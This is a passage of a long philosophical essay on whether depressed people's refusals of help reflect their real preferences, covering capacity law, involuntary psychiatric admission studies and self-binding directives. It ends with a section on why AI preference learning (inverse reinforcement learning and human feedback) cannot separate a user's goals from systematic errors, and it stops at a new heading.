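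In 1988, David Velleman objected to Brandt's instruction to bring the facts to mind vividly. A person can learn the same facts from statistics, a story, a diagram or a film, and each may move her differently. A film of the choir laughing in the interval may make Ruth want to go, while a film of a nervous newcomer standing alone by the tea urn may not, though both could be accurate and vivid. Brandt could tell her to watch every film, but her preference might still depend on the order and on how many times she saw each one.

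Experiments suggest that such effects are common. In one that the economist Robert Sugden (2005) describes in *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, people listened to an annoying noise and then said whether they would hear it again for a sum they knew was made from the first three digits of their social security number. Asked afterwards for the lowest payment they would accept, people with high numbers wanted 60 per cent more than people with low ones. They had all just heard the noise, so missing information can't explain the difference. In other experiments, people who faced the same choice between two options twice within a few minutes changed their answer about a quarter of the time.

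Sugden concludes that in some cases people may have no stable, considered preference. He still thinks it is valuable for people to be able to satisfy the wants they have. For example, on a hot day he buys a sweet drink that he would not have bought if the shop had put it on a lower shelf, and on reflection he is glad he had the opportunity. This view is sensible for cold drinks, but Ruth might feel differently about her daily reluctance to leave the flat, because on reflection she would rather be without it.

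### Wants about wants

Sugden's reflective approval of being able to buy the drink is an attitude towards his own wants. In 1971 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that such attitudes set persons apart from other animals. He distinguished first-order desires, for things such as a drug or a walk, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or not to have some other desire. Frankfurt compared two addicts with equally strong cravings. One hates his craving and wants not to act on it, and when he takes the drug he feels moved by something other than himself. The other is happy to be an addict and would try to restore the craving if it faded.

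Frankfurt also imagined a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand it. He has a second-order desire for the craving but doesn't want to act on it. Frankfurt cared most about which desire a person wants to act on, and he called this kind of second-order desire a volition. Ruth may have one, since she doesn't want to act on her reluctance, though she usually does. A preference utilitarian who counts only endorsed wants could ignore the reluctance and count her wish to be well. This is more practical than consulting an imaginary adviser, because her friend can ask her which of her wants she would like to act on.

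The economist Bryan Caplan uses the same distinction to defend a very different view of mental illness. *The economics of Szasz* (Caplan, 2006) builds on the work of Thomas Szasz, a psychiatrist who rejected the idea of mental illness, and argues that most mental illnesses are extreme preferences. Economists distinguish preferences from constraints. A man may go without a Ferrari because he can't afford one, which is a constraint, or because he would rather spend the money on something else, which is a preference. To tell them apart, Caplan proposes asking whether someone would behave differently with a gun to his head. An alcoholic would put down the glass, but a paralysed man still couldn't walk, so on this test only the paralysed man faces a constraint.

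Depression is an obvious counterexample, because depressed people don't seem to want to be depressed. In *The Depression Preference*, Caplan replies that this confuses preferences with meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's preferences. People with a gene that makes coriander taste unpleasant didn't choose the gene, but they still prefer not to eat coriander. He thinks many alcoholics would press a button to remove their craving, but until they can, they prefer drinking to keeping the peace at home. He says this applies even more strongly to depressed people, who would almost surely rather have different preferences.

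### Alexander's reply to Caplan

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, has argued with Caplan about this for years. In *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness* (2015), he asks you to imagine that someone has secretly implanted a device in you that releases interferon, a hepatitis drug that can cause deep depression. You used to want to work and see your friends, and now you want to lie in bed. An antidote restores your old wants, until one day you run out. You then stay in bed both because you have a new preference and because you lack the antidote, and Alexander doesn't think the two categories can handle this case.

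Caplan answers in *Scott Alexander on Mental Illness* that the boundary is sometimes blurred but that the gun test usually settles which side a case falls on. He also argues that people with alcohol problems have an incentive to express regret because it protects them from blame. He asks whether a psychiatrist should respond any differently to a patient who says "I've gotten tired of my self-destructive preferences, please help me".

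Alexander (2020), in *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych*, thinks that Caplan's meta-preferences nearly solve the problem, provided we distinguish goals, which are wants that people endorse, from urges, which are wants they would rather not have. In his example, Alice has looked forward for years to her eldest child's wedding, with a strength of 100. Just before leaving, she gets a terrible migraine, which gives her an urge of strength 200 to stay in her room. She misses the wedding and is miserable. If someone had threatened to shoot her unless she went, her fear of death would have added 9,999 in favor of going, and she would have gone. The threat changes which want is strongest, but it doesn't show that she really wanted to stay in or that the migraine wasn't an illness.

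On this view, treatment can work by weakening an urge or by strengthening a goal. Alexander imagines a drinker whose wish to look after his family has a strength of 100 and whose urge to drink has a strength of 200. A drug reduces the urge by 20 and a sober group of friends adds 20 to the goal, but he keeps drinking because the urge is still stronger, at 180 to 120. Therapy, a warning from his boss, a large bet on his own sobriety and a useful book together add another 70 to the goal, and he stops drinking because it now exceeds the urge, at 190 to 180. Ruth could also benefit from several kinds of help combined, even if each has failed by itself, although an observer who watched only her choices would see the same refusal every time until the last.

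Sripada questions the assumption that people always do what they most want, which Caplan's argument requires and Alexander's calculations share. He argues that people can also hold back impulses and thoughts, but that this ability is limited. A depressed woman can get out of bed on any given morning if she has a good enough reason, but she can't resist discouraging thoughts all day for months, because nobody can monitor their own mind for that long and few people have learned how. A gun to the head would show only what she can do at one moment, and her difficulty is having to resist so many times. A reader who replied to Caplan had worked in a psychiatric hospital where a doctor told a depressed patient that she could leave once she could hold a conversation without crying. She wanted to go home, but it took her several more days.

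Sripada also puts a dilemma to Caplan. If a depressed man's strongest preference is to lie in bed, it is hard to see why he goes to a clinic every week to get rid of that preference. If his strongest preference is to be rid of it, something must be preventing him from getting what he wants. Caplan could answer that the man's strongest preference changes from day to day. This would explain missed appointments, but it less easily explains why a man would hate lying in bed while he is doing it.

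For a preference utilitarian, how to handle a conflict between wants matters more than whether to call it an illness. Caplan points out that nearly everyone would like to be less lazy or more patient, and he denies that such conflicts are evidence of illness. He may be right that they aren't by themselves. But even if we called Ruth's reluctance a preference, she would also have a preference against it, and we would still have to decide which to satisfy.

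### Would she press the button?

Caplan's button is a simple test. Suppose Ruth could press it and wake up tomorrow without her depression, with no side effects and no effort. She probably would, since she has told her friends that she wants to be well. If so, she has refused change because of the side effects and effort involved and because she doubts it would work. Leaving her alone would then satisfy a want that she would like to lose. The painter is different, because he wouldn't press a button that made him content with accountancy.

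The test is less reliable when other people's attitudes influence the answer. Caplan bets that most gay people in 1960 would gladly have pressed a button that made them straight. He takes this to show that wanting to lose a preference doesn't make it a disorder. Another reader of Caplan objected that a gay man who could move to an island where nobody minded would happily stay as he was. So we could also ask Ruth whether she would still press the button if everyone around her accepted her as she is. She presumably would, because her misery doesn't depend on their disapproval. Alexander admits that his own account has a similar problem, because a person of normal weight who longs to be extremely thin doesn't endorse her hunger, even though it isn't a disease.

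Other people wouldn't press the button. A woman who thinks she deserves to suffer may see a painless cure as escaping her punishment. Another may feel that the cheerful person who woke up tomorrow wouldn't be her, much as some of the Frankfurt patients chose sad music because it made them feel like themselves. Depression may have shaped both women's higher-order wants as well as their lower ones, whereas Ruth opposes her depression by disowning her reluctance.

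We could apply the test again one level up and ask whether the first woman would press a button that removed her belief that she deserves to suffer. If she says no because she thinks the belief is correct, we can ask about her attitude to that answer, and so on without end. Gary Watson made the underlying objection to Frankfurt in 1975. A want about a want is still a want, so adding one to a conflict only adds another competing want. It would need some special authority to settle the conflict, and being higher up doesn't provide that authority.

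Frankfurt replied that people can stop evaluating their desires at some point without being arbitrary. Someone who checks a sum twice and gets the same answer can reasonably decide that it is correct without checking again. He later said that a person identifies with a desire when she is satisfied with it, meaning that she has no interest in changing her state of mind. Michael Bratman pointed out that someone could be satisfied in this sense because of exhaustion or depression. A woman who has stopped questioning her wish to suffer because she is too tired to question anything would count as endorsing it on Frankfurt's account.

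### Where does the standard come from?

We might rule out her endorsement by saying that she isn't thinking clearly, or that her healthy self wouldn't share it. David Enoch asked in *Why Idealize?* (2005) what entitles a desire theorist to say this. We trust a working thermometer over a broken one because there is a temperature for it to measure. Similarly, if things were good independently of our wants, it would make sense to trust the wants of people well placed to recognise what is good. But on a desire theory, things are good because we want them, so her healthy self's wants can't be more accurate than her actual ones. A theorist who favours her healthy self because it would want recovery and friendship seems to have already decided that they are good.

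Sobel has answered part of this. People want a thing for what it is like, or for what they believe it is like. If Ruth turns down a choir because she wrongly imagines that its members would pity her, she hasn't yet expressed any attitude to the real choir. Giving her the facts ensures that her preference is about her actual options, and a desire theorist can insist on that without claiming that any option is good in itself. This answer justifies correcting Ruth's beliefs but not changing her mood, since a depressed person can understand the choir perfectly well and still be indifferent to it.

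A desire theorist could also let each person choose her own adviser. The theorist could ask Ruth whether decisions about her treatment should follow her current preferences or those she would have if she were well. If she chose her healthy self, nobody would have to bring in an outside standard on her behalf. Clare would choose her current self, and so would the woman who thinks she deserves to suffer. Anyone who thinks that woman is wrong about what she deserves will need a reason that doesn't come from her preferences.

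## When may others act against a refusal of help?

Even if treatment would benefit the woman who thinks she deserves to suffer, it doesn't follow that anyone may treat her against her will. A heavy smoker would probably be healthier after a year in a locked house without cigarettes, but his neighbours may not lock him up. What others may do to a person depends on whether she consents, how much force they would need, and how often people with that kind of power misuse it, as well as on how her life would go.

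Preference utilitarians and hedonists have to fit all this into one calculation of results, but they can still take it seriously. Forcing tablets on Ruth would frustrate her desire to make her own decisions, frighten her, and might stop her from seeing a doctor again. So treatment could be good for Ruth even if forcing it on her did more harm than good.

### Why honour a mistaken refusal?

The utilitarian John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others. In his view, a person's own good isn't a sufficient reason, so her friends may argue and plead with her but must let her decide.

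One of Mill's reasons against interfering is that people usually know their own lives better than outsiders do and care more about them. Outsiders rely on general rules that may not fit the case. Even if outsiders are usually right, overriding refusals can do more harm than good. Suppose doctors override ten refusals and are right about seven, doing 5 units of good in each of those seven cases and 15 units of harm in each of the other three. In total, they do 35 units of good and 45 of harm.

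Depression weakens this argument, because people with many symptoms tend to be too pessimistic about their own futures. But Mill also thought that people develop judgement and character by making choices, and that a person's own way of living is best for him partly because it is his own. That gives us some reason to respect even a bad choice.

The history of psychiatry gives another reason not to let doctors override refusals whenever they feel sure of doing good. In 1860 Elizabeth Packard's husband, a minister in Illinois, had her committed to an asylum after she disagreed with him about religion, and she spent three years there. Soviet psychiatrists detained political dissidents with a diagnosis of "sluggish schizophrenia". American psychiatrists classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. Some of these doctors knew they were abusing their power, but others sincerely believed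 they were helping, and such a rule would not have stopped them.

Mill allowed a passer-by to pull back a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. He also made exceptions for children and for people who are delirious or too agitated to think. A modern case shows why many people would extend the exceptions to severe depression. In *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research*, Hindmarch, Hotopf and Owen (2013) retell the case of John Smith, a severely depressed man with a treatable lung condition. His doctors knew he was depressed, but he refused treatment and died without anyone having tried to treat the depression. He might have changed his mind within weeks, and honouring his refusal took away every later choice he could have made.

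Others therefore have good reason to interfere when the harm is grave and permanent, the treatment is likely to work, and there is real doubt about whether the person can judge for herself. Ruth's refusal of the choir isn't such a case, and her refusal of tablets is one only if she can't judge for herself.

### Four abilities

Doctors decide whether a patient can judge for herself by assessing her decision-making capacity. Hindmarch and colleagues describe an influential model by Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum, in which a patient needs four abilities. In Ruth's case they would be:

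- **Understanding:** she can explain what the antidepressant is for and what side effects it may have.
- **Appreciating:** she accepts that she is ill and that the drug might help *her*, not just other people.
- **Reasoning:** she can compare taking the drug with not taking it, and her conclusion follows from what she says.
- **Expressing a choice:** she can tell the doctor yes or no.

These abilities come in degrees, but the doctor has to give a yes-or-no verdict. *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) explains that the law in England and Wales presumes that everyone over 16 has capacity. Capacity is specific to each decision, so a patient may be able to decide about a blood test but not about surgery. She lacks capacity only if she is unable to decide because of an impairment of her mind or brain. An unwise decision isn't enough to show that she lacks capacity.

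If a patient has capacity, doctors must normally accept her refusal. Psychiatry is a partial exception because many countries, including England, have mental health laws based on illness and risk, which allow doctors to detain and treat some people who have capacity. A surgeon can't operate on a patient who has capacity and refuses, even if he thinks her decision is foolish.

### How many depressed patients lack capacity?

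Grisso and Appelbaum (1995), in *The MacArthur Treatment Competence Study. III*, tested people recently admitted to hospital with depression, schizophrenia or heart disease, along with healthy people of similar age and background. Only a minority in each group had significant impairments. Of the 92 depressed patients, 5 per cent did poorly on understanding, 8 per cent on reasoning and 12 per cent on appreciation, and 24 per cent did poorly on at least one. Few did poorly on more than one, so the number who count as impaired depends heavily on which abilities the law requires.

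Other studies give very different figures. In London, Gareth Owen and others judged that 31 per cent of 67 depressed inpatients lacked capacity to decide about their treatment (confidence interval 20 to 44 per cent). Patients with lower mood were much more likely to lack it. In another study, of 35 inpatients, the figure ranged from 3 to 20 per cent depending on the cut-off score, and the attending physician thought only one patient lacked capacity. Among 40 severely depressed patients referred for electroconvulsive therapy, nobody scored below the midpoint on appreciation.

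Hindmarch and colleagues suspect that the standard interview is bad at measuring appreciation in depressed patients. Its designers drew on American court cases about antipsychotic drugs, in which patients often had delusions or didn't believe they were ill. But a depressed patient may know that she is ill. In *Beyond Cognition*, Bursztajn, Harding and colleagues argue from clinical experience that such a patient can understand a drug's risks and benefits and still fail to appreciate the benefits.

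Owen, Freyenhagen and colleagues (2015), in *Temporal inabilities and decision-making capacity in depression*, interviewed depressed patients to find out how depression might impair the capacity to decide about treatment. They argue that this capacity requires certain abilities to think about time, which severely depressed people are more likely to have lost than mildly or moderately depressed people. The severely depressed patients still had some sense of the future. Someone in this condition might be able to plan next week's shopping but not to imagine a spring in which she feels different. If so, she can repeat the odds of recovery, but she can't weigh recovery against the side effects because she can't imagine it happening to her.

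This account of what can go wrong is plausible, but a small set of interviews can't show how common the problem is. The account would also be hard to apply fairly. Owen (2018) warns that these assessments can be biased towards purely intellectual abilities or towards the outcome of the decision. The first bias will lead a doctor to pass anyone who can recite the facts, while the second could lead a doctor to decide that Ruth can't imagine recovery simply because she refuses to try for it, when after eleven years she may have good reason to expect little.

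The philosopher and psychiatrist Jodi Halpern offers a way to tell these apart. She describes patients so certain of a bleak future that no evidence can change their minds. Ruth's doctor could ask whether she would take a tablet that worked for nine people in ten. If she says yes, she can imagine recovering and doubts only that the treatment she was offered would work. If she says it would make no difference because nothing can change for her, there is more reason to doubt her capacity.

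### Passing the test and staying unhappy

Ruth would probably pass a capacity test. She understands the offers, knows she is ill, and can give coherent reasons for refusing. Capacity tests assess how a person decides, and someone can decide competently even if she is too pessimistic, dreads the side effects, no longer cares about company or, like Clare, values a sombre life.

We could raise the standard until Ruth failed, for instance by requiring accurate beliefs about what would make her happier. But then many people without depression would fail too, including some of those who let Levitt's coin decide whether they should leave a job. We could instead demand more ability when more is at stake, as the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock proposed. This fits John Smith's case, where a mistake meant death. But then the same patient may be competent to accept a treatment and not to refuse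 it, which looks like outcome bias unless refusing is the harder or more dangerous decision.

A finding of capacity means that the person has the authority to refuse help, whether or not refusing is good for them.

### A man with two states

Sometimes a treatment alters the mind of the patient who must consent to it. Leentjens and colleagues (2004), in *Manipulation of mental competence*, report the case of a 62-year-old Dutch man with severe Parkinson's disease. Three years earlier, surgeons had implanted electrodes deep in his brain to relieve his symptoms. The stimulation let him move but made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser didn't help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his judgement returned but he became bedridden, and they could find no intermediate setting that avoided both the mania and the immobility.

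A patient could live in a nursing home without brain stimulation, with a clear mind but a body that hardly worked, or on a psychiatric ward with it, manic but able to move and look after himself. His doctors judged him competent only when the stimulation was off, so they asked him then. He chose stimulation and the ward, and they had him legally committed, as he wished.

One reason to give authority to his unstimulated state is that he could think about both lives while in it, which he couldn't do while manic. This is a stronger reason than the claim that the unstimulated man was his real self, since the stimulation had been part of his life for three years and Parkinson's disease had changed him too. Even so, he wasn't in a neutral position, because he was bedridden when he answered, and people will give up a great deal to escape their current suffering.

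Bykvist's method compares how much a person favours each life while living it, so it would produce a verdict without our having to decide which state had authority. Suppose the man would favour the manic life at 9 while living it and the bedridden life at 2, which makes the manic life better for him. If he had calmly chosen the nursing home, the manic life would still be better for him by the same numbers, but his doctors would have had no right to turn the stimulation up against his will.

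Capacity settled the Dutch case because the patient had it in only one state. Meier and D'Sa imagine a woman who has capacity in both states. Her stimulator controls her Parkinson's disease but lowers her mood. She has bowel cancer, and can have a simple operation that leaves the cancer in place or a harder one that might remove it. She understands everything whether the stimulator is on or off, but when it is on she is pessimistic and thinks the harder operation isn't worth the risk, and when it is off she feels able to face it.

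Meier and D'Sa consider five ways to proceed. Doctors could follow the preference the patient has in her usual state, since she will probably live with the result in that state. They could follow her latest decision, as they ordinarily do, or her earliest. They could also write down her reasons in each state and show them to her in the other, though she would always be reading them in one state or the other. Finally, they could change the offer until she gives the same answer in both states. Meier and D'Sa don't pick one, because the choice depends on disputed theories of what makes a preference authentic. They also hold that a doctor may suggest switching the device off but can't insist on it when the patient has capacity.

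The first rule would favour Ruth's depression, since after eleven years that is her usual state. Under the second, the outcome would depend on when the doctor stopped asking. Showing her what she says on better days seems more promising, since it gives her more to consider without deciding in advance which mood is right. But nobody can switch her depression off, and she may have to wait a long time for a better day.

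### Instructions written when well

When he was not manic, the Dutch patient asked his doctors to keep him on the ward. If he demanded to leave while manic, they could point to that request. People with recurring illnesses can make a similar request in a self-binding directive, a document they write while well that asks others to treat them when they are ill, even if they then refuse.

Many people who might need such a directive like the idea. Tania Gergel and colleagues analysed written comments from 565 respondents to a British survey of people with bipolar disorder, published in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2021. Eighty-two per cent endorsed self-binding directives, and most of those explained that their thinking became distorted when they were unwell. Twelve per cent rejected them, some because they feared coercion. The respondents had volunteered for an online survey and most were white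 women, so the percentages may not hold for everyone with the disorder. The survey also provides little evidence about people with depression alone, who may not notice such a sharp change in their thinking.

A directive has an advantage over a doctor's opinion because the patient herself decides which refusals to discount. Following it raises no great difficulty if she has since lost capacity. If she still has capacity when she refuses, enforcing it means letting an earlier competent decision override a later one, and Meier and D'Sa point out that English law lets the later decision prevail. She may also have forgotten what the treatment was like when she wrote the directive. Ruth can't use a directive in the ordinary way because she hasn't been well for eleven years, but she could still authorise her sister now to insist on an appointment later.

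### Do patients approve afterwards?

People who never wrote a directive may still be glad that others stepped in. For *Patients’ views of involuntary hospital admission after one and three months*, Priebe, Katsakou and colleagues interviewed 2,326 people within a week of their involuntary admission to psychiatric hospitals in 11 European countries. When asked later whether it had been right to admit them, 55 per cent thought so after one month and 63 per cent after three months. The three-month figure ranged from 46 to 86 per cent across countries.

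The researchers reached only about half of the eligible patients at the start, and 1,613 of the original 2,326 after three months. The share of the original group who approved of their admission would be about 44 per cent if everyone who dropped out disapproved, and about 74 per cent if they all approved. So a majority may have approved, but the study can't establish this. Most of the patients had schizophrenia or a similar disorder, and only about 17 per cent of those who stayed in the study had depression or another mood disorder.

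Results in England were less favourable. At 20 hospitals outside the main study, 50 per cent approved after three months. In a separate year-long study, researchers interviewed 778 involuntary patients at the start but only 396 a year later. Of the 396, 40 per cent thought their admission was justified.

A smaller London study checked whether patients had regained capacity before asking for their views. About a month after admission, 35 of 94 people who had lacked capacity had regained it, and 29 of those 35 said others had made the right decisions for them. Among those who still lacked capacity and could answer, only 41 per cent agreed. This is encouraging for people who recover their judgement, but they were a minority of the patients, and some may have said what they thought would get them home sooner.

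Involuntary patients sometimes want to be in hospital. In *Psychiatric patients’ attitudes towards being hospitalized*, a Norwegian study, nearly a third of them said so after admission. Other patients accept that they needed help without welcoming it. *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal* reports that two thirds of patients at two South African hospitals recognised at discharge that they had needed admission, but only a little over a third were pleased about it.

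The methods staff use may also matter. In data from ten European countries, *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* found that 58 per cent of patients who received medication by force approved of their admission three months later, compared with 65 per cent of the others. Staff may have used force on patients who were already more opposed, so the force itself may not explain the gap. Patients whom Katsakou and colleagues (2011) interviewed often thought something milder would have been enough, including some who agreed they had needed urgent treatment.

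### Being glad afterwards

The psychiatrist Alan Stone called the idea that later gratitude could justify compulsory treatment the "thank you theory". Even if every patient had approved, the theory would have a serious weakness, because the treatment may have produced the gratitude. Nora, who wants to stay depressed while she is depressed, would be glad of her recovery once she had recovered. But Arneson would also be glad that he had taken the pill that replaced his love for his family with a love of television.

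The philosopher Elizabeth Harman examined this kind of reasoning in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009). One of her examples is a teenager deciding whether to have a baby now. If she does, she will love the child and reasonably be glad that she didn't wait. But it doesn't follow that she ought to have the baby now. She will be glad because she loves that particular child, and she doesn't yet have that reason.

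In the same way, a former patient may be glad she was forcibly admitted because she met her husband on the ward. Even if she is glad of the treatment itself, we need to know what she would have thought without it. If Nora had stayed depressed, she might have been equally glad that everyone left her alone. We can't learn this from the follow-up studies, because they include only people who were admitted.

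Later approval is still some evidence. Over a third of the European patients who answered did not clearly approve after three months, so admission doesn't automatically make people grateful for it. Approval is stronger evidence when a person remembers both conditions well, and when treatment has restored attachments she had before the illness, as when she is glad to enjoy her children again. It would be stronger still if she had agreed to the treatment beforehand. Without any of these, her approval may show only that the treatment changed what she wanted.

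### Offers that leave the decision with her

Ruth's friends don't have to choose between forcing her and doing nothing. They can offer her a trial that she is free to stop. Suppose again that she values recovery at 20, puts the burden of treatment at 4, and refuses because she gives it only a 10 per cent chance of working. Now suppose that the first part costs her only 1 and will show whether the treatment works, and that she has to bear the other 3 only if it does. The trial is worth

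$$-1 + 0.1 \times (20 - 3) = 0.7 ,$$

so she should accept, although she is exactly as pessimistic as before. Her doctor doesn't have to persuade her that she is wrong.

Real trials can be slow, hard to reverse or inconclusive. Antidepressants often take weeks to work, stopping them can cause withdrawal symptoms, and nothing fully erases the experience of taking them. An evening at the choir is much easier to reverse, but one bad evening is weak evidence of how the next ten would go.

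Her doctor can also correct her beliefs, which is the least intrusive option if he does it honestly. If her chance of recovery is 30 per cent, he should tell her so, not say 60 to get her to agree. Meynen (2011), in *Depression, possibilities, and competence*, suggests that cues in a depressed person's surroundings might help her see more possibilities and so improve her capacity to decide. Ruth might find it easier to imagine recovering after an hour with someone who had been depressed for ten years and got better. The proposal is still untested, and it would do little for a woman who believes she could recover but no longer cares whether she does.

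For someone who dreads the beginning, making the first step easier may help more. Ruth's sister could sit with her in the waiting room and cook that evening. Practical help can turn into pressure, though, so her sister should also make it easy for Ruth to say no.

More support can reduce the need for force in more severe illness too. In *Reduction of Involuntary Admissions in Patients With Severe Psychotic Disorders*, 34 per cent of patients had an involuntary admission in the two years before they joined a programme of intensive community care, and 9 per cent had one during the next four years. The study had no comparison group, and people often join such programmes after an unusually bad period, so some would have improved anyway. The patients' psychotic disorders also differ from Ruth's condition.

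Clare would probably refuse even a trial, because she is afraid she would come to like the result. If she has capacity and isn't in danger, her friends can tell her once that they think she is wrong, and then keep visiting her at the farm.

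## What does an AI system learn from the choices of unhappy people?

Ruth's friends can ask her why she refuses their offers, and some of them knew her before she was ill. An AI system that suggests activities or answers questions usually has much less information about its users. Engineers often build such systems by preference learning, which means training or steering them with data on what people choose, rate highly or say they want. If an unhappy user turns down every change, her data can look the same as a contented user's.

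### From choices and ratings to preferences

In inverse reinforcement learning, a system infers what a person is trying to achieve from what she does. Engineers describe the situations she can be in, the actions she can take and where each action leads. The system then looks for a reward function that makes sense of her behaviour, meaning a rule that scores each action in each situation. If a driver always slows down near schools, a good reward function will give driving fast there a low score. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain that a reward function is more useful than copying the person's behaviour when the system has to do better than she does or pursue her goals somewhere new.

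The system also needs an assumption about how people get from goals to actions. A common one is that they are noisily rational, which means that they choose better options more often but sometimes slip. If $V(a)$ is the value of option $a$ to a person, the chance that she chooses it is

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{V(a)}}{\sum_b e^{V(b)}} ,$$

where the sum covers all her options. Suppose that seeing a friend is worth 2 units more to her than staying in. She will then go out 88 per cent of the time and stay in 12 per cent of the time.

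Engineers train language models, the systems behind chatbots, somewhat differently. A model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing. People then compare pairs of its answers and say which they prefer. Engineers use these comparisons, usually with the same formula, to train a second system, the preference model, that predicts which answer people will like better. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce answers the preference model scores highly. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) note in *Who's in Charge?* that companies now also train models on artificial examples based on written principles, but that human feedback is still central.

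Both methods assume that people tend to choose, or rate highly, what they want more, and that their mistakes are mostly random. Under these assumptions, if a woman valued seeing a friend 2 units more than staying in, the chance that she would refuse ten times in a row by accident would be less than one in a billion. After ten refusals, the system will therefore infer that she prefers to stay in. But someone who is too pessimistic about her friends will probably make the same mistake every time, so her mistakes won't cancel out. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that such repeated mistakes mislead a system that expects only random ones.

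### Ten refusals and three explanations

Leah, an invented user, has an AI assistant that manages her calendar. It has suggested ten times that she see a friend, and she has declined every time. She may want solitude. She may want company but expect her friends to reject her. Or she may want company but lack the energy to get dressed and cross town.

Bayes' rule says how the assistant should revise the probability of each explanation when it gets new data:

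$$P(H_i \mid D) = \frac{P(D \mid H_i)\,P(H_i)}{\sum_j P(D \mid H_j)\,P(H_j)} .$$

Here $P(H_i)$ is the probability of an explanation before the data, known as the prior, and $P(D \mid H_i)$ is the likelihood, the chance of seeing the data if that explanation is true. Suppose the priors are 50 per cent for solitude, 30 per cent for fear of rejection and 20 per cent for lack of energy. Suppose also that on each explanation Leah would decline any one suggestion 90 per cent of the time. The chance of ten refusals is then $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 per cent, whichever explanation is true. For solitude, the rule gives

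$$\frac{0.35 \times 0.5}{0.35 \times 0.5 + 0.35 \times 0.3 + 0.35 \times 0.2} = 0.5 ,$$

which is the prior. The 0.35 cancels out, and it would cancel out after a thousand refusals too. The assistant can now predict very well that Leah will decline the next suggestion, but it has learned nothing about why.

The blog post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this to two theories in physics that make exactly the same predictions. No experiment can change their relative probability, but a physicist can use either one and get the right answer. Leah's assistant can't treat the three explanations as interchangeable, because they call for different help. If she wants solitude, it should stop suggesting visits. If she expects rejection, she might like to know that a friend has been asking after her. If she is exhausted, a friend could come to her.

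To tell the explanations apart, the assistant needs an observation that is more likely under one than under the others. Suppose a friend offers to drop in for twenty minutes and bring supper. The offer demands little energy, so Leah is much more likely to accept it if exhaustion was the obstacle. With made-up chances of her accepting under each explanation, the probabilities change as follows.

| | Wants solitude | Expects rejection | Lacks energy |
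|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the ten suggestions | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| After ten refusals | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Chance that she would accept the short visit | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| If she accepts it | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| If she declines it | 58% | 31% | 10% |

After ten refusals from which the assistant learned nothing, Leah's one acceptance makes lack of energy the most likely explanation. A different offer would test for fear of rejection. If a friend wrote that she missed Leah and had kept Saturday free for her, Leah would have less reason to think she wasn't welcome, but the journey would be just as tiring. Leah's other behaviour could also help. If she writes long messages to her friends and deletes them before sending, she probably doesn't want solitude.

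The assistant could also ask her. If she says she misses her friends but can't face the journey, that is far better evidence than another refusal. But the assistant would have to interpret her answer too, since a woman ashamed of being afraid may say she just likes her own company. She may also have more than one reason, as Ruth probably does.

The assistant may never collect any of this evidence. If it treats the refusals as proof that Leah wants solitude, it will stop suggesting visits, and she will have no chance to accept one. Its mistake would then last for the same reason the woman's did when she kept betting on green and never found out that black would have won more often.

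### Goals and errors can explain the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the difficulty is much more general. They describe a person with a reward function $R$, which contains her goals, and a planner $p$, which turns goals into behaviour and includes all her biases and limitations. Her policy $\pi$ is what she would do in every possible situation, so that

$$p(R) = \pi .$$

They generously assume that the system already knows her whole policy, $\pi$, and only has to work out which part comes from her goals and which from her errors. But for any reward function, some planner would produce exactly the behaviour the system sees. One such planner ignores the reward function and always outputs $\pi$.

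So all of the following fit everything Leah does.

- She is perfectly rational, and wants to do exactly what she does at each moment.
- She has no goals, and her behaviour is just a set of habits.
- She wants the exact opposite of what she does, and always picks the worst action available.

The last two explanations are silly, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't rule them out by preferring simpler theories, as scientists usually do. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation of Leah's behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce that behaviour. Each of the three explanations above adds only a line or two to this minimum, so they are all among the simplest.

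A realistic explanation is probably much longer. It would have to include how pessimistic Leah is about friends and about strangers, how quickly she tires, and how much weight she gives to this evening over next week. Irrelevant numbers, like the social security numbers in the experiment with the annoying noise, seem to sway people more when they are buying chocolate than when they are buying wine. A full account of a person has to include details like that. This part of the argument is a conjecture because nobody has precisely defined a realistic explanation.

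Armstrong and Mindermann's other result doesn't depend on the conjecture. If we take any sensible account of Leah's goals and errors and reverse both, so that she wants the opposite and plans in the opposite way, the reversals cancel out. Her behaviour stays the same, and the program is hardly any longer. A system that prefers simpler accounts therefore can't tell whether Leah wants company or wants to avoid it. If it guesses wrong and then acts efficiently on her behalf, it could do her great harm.

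This is consistent with the example of the short visit, where the assistant learned a lot from a single acceptance. It could do so only because we had already assumed how someone who was lonely and tired would behave, and how someone who wanted solitude would. Without those assumptions, Leah's acceptance also fits a woman who loves solitude but can't say no to a friend.

People make judgements like this about each other all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share beliefs about which goals are likely and what behaviour is reasonable, and that they can't have learned these beliefs from observing behaviour alone. The paper calls these beliefs normative assumptions. For instance, most people assume that someone who cries when she talks about her old friends misses them. Engineers would have to build some such assumptions into a system before it could learn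 the rest from data.

Owain Evans and colleagues developed a method that estimates people's preferences together with biases such as giving too much weight to the present. Suppose someone keeps agreeing to start treatment in three months and refuses each time the day arrives. A system using this method might correctly infer that she wants to get well but gives too much weight to the present. A system designed to account only for random mistakes might conclude that she doesn't much care about getting well. But the first system would be right because its designers had decided that overvaluing the present is an error. An economist who thinks, as Caplan does, that people who put off treatment are doing what they prefer would have designed it differently, and the person's choices couldn't show who was right.

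### What users rate highly

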